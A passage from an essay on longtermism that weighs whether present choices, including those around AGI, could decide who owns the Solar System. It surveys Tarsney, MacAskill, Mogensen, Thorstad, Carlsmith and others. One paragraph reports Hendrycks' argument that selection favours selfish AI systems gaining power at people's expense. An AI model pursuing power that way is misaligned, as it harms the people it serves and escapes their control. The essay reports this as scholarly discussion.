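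Nobody knows how often events that nullify the effects of earlier choices happen, and this uncertainty makes lasting effects more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such events happen once a century and a 10% chance that they happen once every ten million years. A choice made today then has about a 9% chance of still mattering in a million years. Calculating from the average rate alone, about one event every 110 years, would put that chance at practically zero.

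Tarsney finds that the case for the grant is strong if people simply maximise expected value, but that case may depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits. He doesn't settle whether people should act on such chances. The problem is less serious for a government negotiating a major treaty, because a treaty can affect the future far more than $1 million can.

### Whether history will settle down

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't show that it will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. He thinks AGI could end the main causes of change.

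In Tarsney's model, this would mean r falls over time, much as the risk of losing power falls for a government that reaches lock-in escape velocity. Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly to make longtermism harder to defend. He also points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry us most today, so new ones may keep appearing.

The roulette comparison supports only part of what MacAskill needs, because the ball settles but nobody at the table can choose the slot. Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than weakness. Someone who knew the chance of every consequence could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough scientific discoveries and correct predictions in it to persuade them to follow it. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions approached chance five years ahead,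 although Tarsney notes that it remained significantly better than chance.

### Effects that seem to have lasted for centuries

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past events last. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced villages in parts of what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compared districts just inside the boundary of this system with districts just outside it. Nearly two centuries after the forced labour ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and their children were more likely to have stunted growth.

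Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found an even longer-lasting effect in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). Among German towns where Jews lived at the time of the Black Death, those that had massacred Jews in 1348–50 were more likely to attack them in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party more votes. The connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders can weaken old attitudes.

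Other effects disappear quickly. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by Donald Davis and David Weinstein, found that the typical Japanese city bombed by the Allies was back to its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years. This was probably because the harbours and flat land that had attracted people were still there.

The economist Morgan Kelly has questioned many of the findings of lasting effects. Neighbouring places tend to have similar soil, weather, languages and incomes, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Two maps can also seem to match by chance if both vary smoothly from one region to the next. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced their historical causes with random patterns that also varied smoothly. In most of the studies, the random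 patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

Many of the effects are less certain than they seemed, though they may still be real. Dell's comparison of districts on either side of a boundary should be less vulnerable to the problem than comparisons across a whole continent.

Even if all these findings were correct, we could infer little from them about effects over millions of years, because an effect that usually lasts a few centuries would almost certainly be gone within 10,000 years. The studies are also better evidence that choices can have long effects than that people can choose those effects. The officials who ran the Spanish mines, for example, wanted silver and did not plan to affect the height of Peruvian children two centuries after the system ended.

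### Whether technology leaves us any choice

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and end it with an appeal for engineers to join them. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but they also have some good evidence.

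Part of that evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process now used to make the world's aluminium. More recently, the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

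The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) suggests in *Convergence* that if such coincidences show that inventions are inevitable, rerunning history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities with street grids, money, tax officials, professional armies and a monarch. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that any country that refuses a powerful technology will fall behind those that adopt it.

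Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that most inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never been born, we would still have telephones. But simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that governments can't affect a technology that needs huge data centres and chips from a few factories.

The essay argues that the real test of restraint is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. It treats two apparent cases of restraint as weaker tests, because countries could limit nuclear power while they had coal and gas, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

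But those efforts achieved a lot. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Counterexamples to the essay's rule are also hard to find, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up had a good substitute or brought its benefits too slowly.

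Their rule may still hold for AI, since few technologies promise such large and rapid advantages. But they accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and a delay could change who owns the Solar System. Even two years, a short time in the history of technology, would be an overwhelming head start if industry doubled every month.

Aztec and Spanish societies, for example, may have been moving in similar directions, but the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships first. Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries.

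The atomic bomb is another example. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome probably split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and German chemists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. If Fermi had understood his results, several governments could have started work on a bomb well before the Second World War. Someone would probably have built one eventually, but it might not have been the United States.

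The order in which technologies arrive could matter too. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. For example, if reliable methods for inspecting another country's AI came before self-copying factories, governments could agree to divide the asteroids before either side was able to take most of them. If the factories came first, one side might take most of the asteroids before governments could reach an agreement.

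*Why do we need social singularity?* uses the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This describes a single society well but is less accurate when countries are rivals, because a country that rejects a technology may have to live with the decisions of one that adopts it.

Another reply, discussed in *Human agency at stake*, is that technological determinism is compatible with accidents of history that lead to different outcomes. The paper warns that this reply can end up attributing history to the will of individuals. The warning is fair for history in general, but a few executives and heads of government do have unusual influence over AI.

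### Whether competition would favour the same settlers

Competition could also determine what the winners are like. Suppose some settlers use everything they produce to grow, while others spend part of it on art, rest or care for the weak. The first group will grow faster and, given enough time and space, end up with nearly everything.

Nick Bostrom described this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He feared that competition among digital workers could eliminate play, humour and perhaps consciousness if these didn't help anyone earn a living. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that evolution will apply to AI because AI systems will differ, pass on their traits and vary in how widely they spread. He expects this to favour selfish systems that gain power at people's expense.

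In the Solar System, how far this process goes depends on how much growth the other settlers give up. Suppose pure expanders own 1% of a million-tonne industry in space and double their part of it every year, while everyone else spends a tenth of each year's growth on other things and so grows 1.9-fold. Together they would use as much material as Mercury contains after about 52 years, and the expanders would have about 13% of it. The expanders would have needed about 90 years to reach half.

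If everyone else spent half their growth on other things, the expanders would get more than 99.99%. Competition is therefore a serious threat to settlers who enjoy their wealth early, but a much smaller one to those who give up only a little growth.

Settlers who care about happiness could also reinvest everything until there was nothing left to claim, and create good lives afterwards. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* discusses an argument by Carl Shulman that they could expand almost as fast this way as settlers who care only about expansion. Instructions to create good lives later would take up very little of a space probe's memory. Shulman suggests they might slow the probes by only a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years.

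This requires the settlers, or the machines acting for them, to keep the same goals while they wait. It also assumes that nobody can take their territory afterwards. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls Shulman's argument "far from unassailable" and says that the extent to which competition favours expansion may depend heavily on which values are competing.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides may build weapons although both would prefer to spend the money on something else. They can stop if they make an agreement they both trust. The second is competition from "locusts", his name for beings who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. An agreement won't help against them because they have no wish to stop.

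Good values might have other disadvantages. People who refuse to lie or exploit others could lose to rivals who are willing to. They might also have to protect fragile human bodies, or use more resources to make sure that their successors share their values.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts or restrictions on their growth. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a single authority at the highest level could control evolution in this way, perhaps by taxing activities that only provide a competitive advantage. The authority could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but it would have to exist before the pure expanders became too strong to control.

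Carlsmith also warns that an authority powerful enough to stop dangerous competitors could become a tyranny or prevent people from learning and experimenting. But if such an authority is possible, competition doesn't make one outcome inevitable. The Solar System could end up with unrestricted competition or with an authority that limits it, and events over the next few years could affect which happens.

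Unrestricted competition might not always have the same winner either. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Settlers who do best while asteroids are free for anyone to claim might do badly once every asteroid has an owner. The result could then depend on who controlled the most territory when the conditions changed.

Even locusts would probably be extremely intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith still thinks a world of locusts could be very bad.

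### Whether everyone would come to want the same thing

People might also reach the same outcome by thinking carefully. American, Chinese and AI-run space programmes would all discover the same physics. They might eventually adopt the same values too, if some ways of living really are better than others and superintelligent advisers could explain why.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that the outcome would be much the same whatever we choose. For that to happen, most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and also want to act on it. They might do the first without the second, just as plenty of people think that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. If there is no moral truth beyond what people care about, there is even less reason to expect people with different starting points to agree. Some people might never examine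 their values, or might make their beliefs permanent before they do.

Past moral agreement isn't strong evidence that everyone will eventually agree. People with very different ideals all want food, safety and medicine, so they can support many of the same policies. Their differences could matter much more if they had a billion times as much energy. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would use the Sun very differently from someone who wants a few million people to live close to nature.

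In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even one moral mistake could keep a society from achieving most of what it might have. For example, people could be rich, free and peaceful while mistreating trillions of digital minds. If there were ten questions this important, and a society had a 90% chance of getting each one right, it would have only about a 35% chance of getting them all right. Two societies that both seemed wonderful to their citizens could therefore differ enormously in value.

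People wouldn't have to agree if they could trade. Suppose one group wants Earth left as it is and another wants to run as many digital minds as possible. The second group could leave Earth its sunlight, which is only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one was much weaker than the other.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade of this kind could be a more promising route to a very good future than complete agreement. It works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Threats are another danger, because a group could threaten to create something others hate unless they give it what it wants. Forethought also notes that a dictatorship would lose the gains from trade between different moral views. Trade can therefore make the outcome depend less on who is strongest, but only if several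 groups still have something to bargain with.

People could also converge on values that are not very good. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept MacAskill's point that humans rarely harm others for its own sake. But they argue that harming people is easier than helping them, so people who pursue their own interests will tend to hurt others along the way. They agree that values could become locked in, but think concern for the distant future is unlikely to be one of them while people continue to favour themselves and those close to them.

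If they are right, the owners of the Solar System might behave selfishly whichever country they came from. It would still matter a great deal who the owners were, because a selfish owner in Washington would spend the wealth on different people than a selfish owner in Beijing would.

### Which features are open and which are not

Physical limits would be the same under any political system. Messages could not travel faster than light, and computers would still produce waste heat. Useful inventions such as efficient solar collectors would probably also appear under many different governments, though perhaps at different times.

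Most civilisations would want a lot of energy, because it helps with almost any goal. Astronomers near another star might detect the same infrared glow whether a democracy, a dictator or machines without feelings had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

Who owns the collectors is much more open, because the machines would work equally well for any owner. Which minds the energy supports and how their rulers treat them are also open, at least if competition leaves the rulers some freedom. A government could use the same computers to run billions of people who are happy or who are prisoners.

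Energy use could also depend partly on politics. A secure world government could decide not to capture most of the Sun's light. Countries in a divided Solar System would find it much harder to limit themselves, because each would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

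## Whether we should expect to live at a decisive time

Even if it is still undecided who will own the Solar System, it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were living in the years that decide it. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and could exist for millions more, so almost everyone who ever lives will live at some other time.

MacAskill based his 2020 case against the hinge of history on this coincidence. He measures the influence of a time by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. He excludes investing those resources because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At 5% interest after inflation, £1 grows to about £17,000 in 200 years, so the case for saving it is strong unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

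He then asks whether we are among the very most influential people ever, for example among the top million, out of an astronomical number.

### How low the starting odds are

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. MacAskill sets his by reasoning as if each of us were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. For example, someone who knows only that they live in Scotland, which has 5.4 million people, should give themselves a 1 in 54,000 chance of being among its 100 funniest residents. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

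Counting periods of time instead of people gives less extreme odds. If civilisation lasts a million years, a given century has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential, and a given five-year period has a 1 in 200,000 chance.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by how many times more likely we would be to see it if a claim were true than if it were false. To reach even odds that a given century is the most influential, this ratio would have to be about 10,000. For a five-year period, it would have to be about 200,000. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, so it would take 12 independent trials, all supporting the same claim, to reach 200,000. MacAskill doubts that the case for the hinge comes close, because it consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened.

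### When ordinary evidence is enough

Very unlikely things often happen to people, and they have no trouble believing them. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, out of roughly 100 billion who have ever lived, and he didn't need extraordinary reasoning to know it.

MacAskill accepts that evidence can justify believing something very improbable. If someone shuffles a pack and deals out all 52 cards, the odds against that exact sequence were about 10^68 to one, but anyone who looks at the table can believe it. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. He thinks the claim that we live at a decisive time is like the ordered pack, because the obvious alternative is that we have made a mistake. We might make this mistake because people notice what is happening around them more than what happened long ago or might happen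 later. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

Suppose the most influential five-year period would certainly look that way to the people in it, but 1% of other periods would too, because people reason badly. If the prior probability that a given period is the most influential is 1 in 200,000, a period that looks the most influential has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being so. If the prior is 1 in 400, the chance is about 20%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore reach different conclusions because they chose different priors.

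### Why early periods may deserve better odds

Our period is too unusual to treat like any other. Everyone still lives on one planet and can contact almost anyone else instantly. A given sum of money is also a much larger share of the economy than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy.

Economic growth is also unusually fast. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must eventually slow. Until it does, people will discover new technologies quickly and be more likely to discover one that decides the future. MacAskill considers this the best argument that our time is unusually influential.

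The table shows how favouring early periods changes the odds. It treats all periods within the early stage alike.

| Assumption | This century | A given five-year period | Strength of evidence needed for even odds on the five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period in a million years is equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 10% chance that the most influential period falls in the next 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 |
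| 50% chance that it falls in the next 10,000 years | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% chance that it falls in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 400 |

The length of the early stage matters a great deal. MacAskill thought that people might stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and that even after they had settled the Solar System, one group could still influence everyone fairly easily. But if self-copying factories could fill the Solar System within decades, the early stage might be much shorter, and we should then give each year of it a higher chance of being decisive.

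### The 2019 debate

MacAskill first published the argument as a blog post in September 2019, and it drew long replies. Wiblin and Harris (2020) went through the main replies with him in a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*.

Toby Ord proposed a different prior. He treats the hinge as an event that could happen in any century and hasn't happened yet. His formula gives the next century a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of centuries that have passed without a hinge. After 1,000 centuries of human history, the probability is about 1 in 2,000. Counting by population instead of time gives about 5%, because a large share of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

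MacAskill objects that the answer depends on when the count starts. If it started with the first life on Earth, about 40 million centuries ago, the formula would give 1 in 80 million. The formula would also have given the first century of human existence an even chance of being the hinge. These are good reasons not to rely on Ord's figures, but MacAskill's own prior has a similar problem because it depends on how many people or centuries are still to come.

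Carl Shulman gave a reason to favour early centuries without relying on a special formula. Suppose each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling everything that follows, through extinction or lock-in, if no earlier century has done so. This century then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one, ten times the even-handed figure. A century 100,000 years from now has a lower chance, because there is about a 63% chance that an earlier one will already have settled the matter.

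The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that calendar time may be the wrong measure. If growth speeds up, a single decade could include as many important inventions as a normal century. A five-year period with fifty years' worth of progress should then get ten times the usual odds, or 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 400. MacAskill agreed that another jump in growth was possible, and put the chance at around 10% this century. But he pointed out that long-term plans are harder to carry out when everything is changing. VHS beat Betamax, but DVDs soon replaced both. If video technology had stood still for a thousand years, the victory of VHS would have mattered for that long.

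After allowing for how unusual the present is, MacAskill gave this century a 0.1% to 1% chance of being the most influential. Another commenter, Greg Lewis, replied that nobody may ever be more confident than that, so if every generation waits for better evidence, even the one living in the most influential century won't act. MacAskill agreed that people could reasonably act on a low probability, but not that they should devote all their resources to the present, since people in 50 years might be just as confident about their own time.

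All of these estimates start from periods of time, but it may be more useful to start from an event, such as the arrival of AGI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the arrival of AGI will be the most influential period ever, and a 40% chance that AGI arrives in the next five years. Then the chance that the next five years include the most influential period is at least 8%. Evidence like METR's can raise the 40% estimate. MacAskill's doubts apply mainly to the 20% estimate, because nobody has seen AGI arrive anywhere.

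### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. Parfit called our time the hinge because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will come after us. If we knew that his version was true, we would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century, because we would already know that humanity would survive.

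Mogensen suggests saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This changes how we calculate the chance that this century is the most influential one left. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that humanity has 10,000 centuries left, including this one. The right method is to work out this century's chance in each possible future and then average the results. If this is the last century, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the average is 10% × 1 + 90% × 1/10,000, or just over 10%. Using the average number of centuries left, about 9,000, would wrongly give a chance of 1 in 9,000.

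William Kiely had made a similar point in 2019. MacAskill admitted he wasn't entirely comfortable with how his prior handled extinction, but said he was interested in the long futures people could bring about if they succeeded. In those futures, our chance of being the most influential people would still be tiny.

Mogensen has the better argument about extinction, because the short futures are the ones people are trying to prevent. His point gives less support to the view that a treaty or a dictator could shape the Solar System for a million years. Such lasting influence requires a long future, and in this example's long future, this century's starting odds are still 1 in 10,000.

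### Whether later people will be better placed

MacAskill also argues that people's influence over the future has grown and will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium, and that slavery was natural. MacAskill thinks the best way for that person to improve the distant future would have been to pass their money on to us. Even in 1970, scientists did not know that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2300 may wish we had saved our money for them.

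Mogensen replies that this shows mainly that we are better placed than earlier people. It provides little evidence about whether people in 1600 were better placed than people in 1200, so there isn't much of a trend to extend.

He also finds MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent persuading people to become altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, longtermists would always be investing and would never have to choose between the two. Spending and investing may also both have become more effective. If a pound did 100 times as much good in 2020 as in 1600 whether people spent it or invested it, the trend would give us no reason to invest rather than spend.

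Later people's greater knowledge also helps only if they still have a choice. In one of MacAskill's examples, we have a 60% chance of using some resources well and later people have an 80% chance. If a wrong decision and a lost opportunity are both worth nothing, leaving the decision to them is better only if there is more than a 75% chance that they will still be able to make it. The chance may be that high for laws about trade between the stars, but this is much less clear for the ownership of Mercury if machines could reach it within decades.

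### The time of perils

Many people who think we live at a decisive time, including Ord in *The Precipice*, assume that the danger of extinction is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils.

The assumption matters because a high risk can't continue for long without ending civilisation. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have about a one in five billion chance of surviving another 10,000 years. If humanity didn't survive, no human institution could shape the Solar System for millions of years.

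The philosopher David Thorstad examines the assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a model in which every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the cut saves more lives now, but the survivors can expect a shorter future.

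The result is very different if the danger passes. This table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
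| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now does much for the long-run future only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to take precautions, but if the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but give few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural disasters make up only a tiny part of the total risk, which Ord puts at one in six this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth. He also considers an economic argument that richer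 societies will spend more on safety, but replies that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology.

But he deliberately leaves out the possibility that matters most here, which is that AI could end the danger. The EA Forum entry on the time of perils quotes Shulman's suggestion that the same AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If so, the AI that made civilisation safe could also make its government permanent, so the rules it enforced would matter enormously.

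Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, breaks the AI version of the argument into 18 premises, including that aligned AI could deal with every other major risk. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 are true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be under 2%. Rethink Priorities thinks a low probability is reasonable, but says the list is provisional and some premises may not be necessary. Several premises are about whether the future would be good, which doesn't affect whether choices made now would shape it.

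### Whether we might be in a simulation

Seeming to live at a decisive time could also be a sign that we live in a simulation. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. A decisive period would be an obvious one to simulate. If our descendants ran 1,000 detailed simulations of the years around the arrival of AGI, only one in 1,001 people who seemed to live then would be in the original.

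The suspicion that we live in a simulation depends on whether anyone would run such simulations and whether the people in them would be conscious, and nobody knows either. It also gives us little reason to act differently. If we are in a simulation, our choices probably won't affect a real Solar System, but if we aren't, they might affect it for millions of years. The suspicion is meant to undermine the claim that our time is decisive, but it also partly supports that claim, because future historians would have more reason to simulate our time if it had been important.

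### The most influential, or influential enough

MacAskill's scepticism in 2020 and his estimate in 2025 that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value can both be right. If a later century removes half, ours won't be the most influential, but its effects could still be very large and last for millions of years. In the 2020 interview, he said his original post had conflated how much of the future a period settles with how much good extra resources can do then.

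The two positions are still in some tension. If this century removes a third of the variance, at most two later centuries can remove as much. This century would then be among the top three of the 10,000 centuries in a million years, which has a prior probability of only about 1 in 3,300. His later estimate therefore also needs strong evidence. His views on how soon AI will arrive have changed since 2020.

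To answer yes to the question about the Solar System, we need only the weaker claim that our choices could have large and lasting effects there in a direction we can foresee. It doesn't matter if people in the year 50,000 have even more influence, as long as they don't undo what we did. Li Si couldn't have known whether his moment was the most important in 10,000 ages. But Qin unified China in 221 BC, and although its dynasty collapsed 15 years later, the idea of a single Chinese state has lasted more than 2,000 years.

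The weaker claim also has better starting odds. At most 100 periods can each settle 1% or more of what is still open, because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. Over a million years, the starting odds that a given five-year period is one of them could be as high as 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 200,000 for being the most influential. Giving more weight to early periods could raise these odds further.
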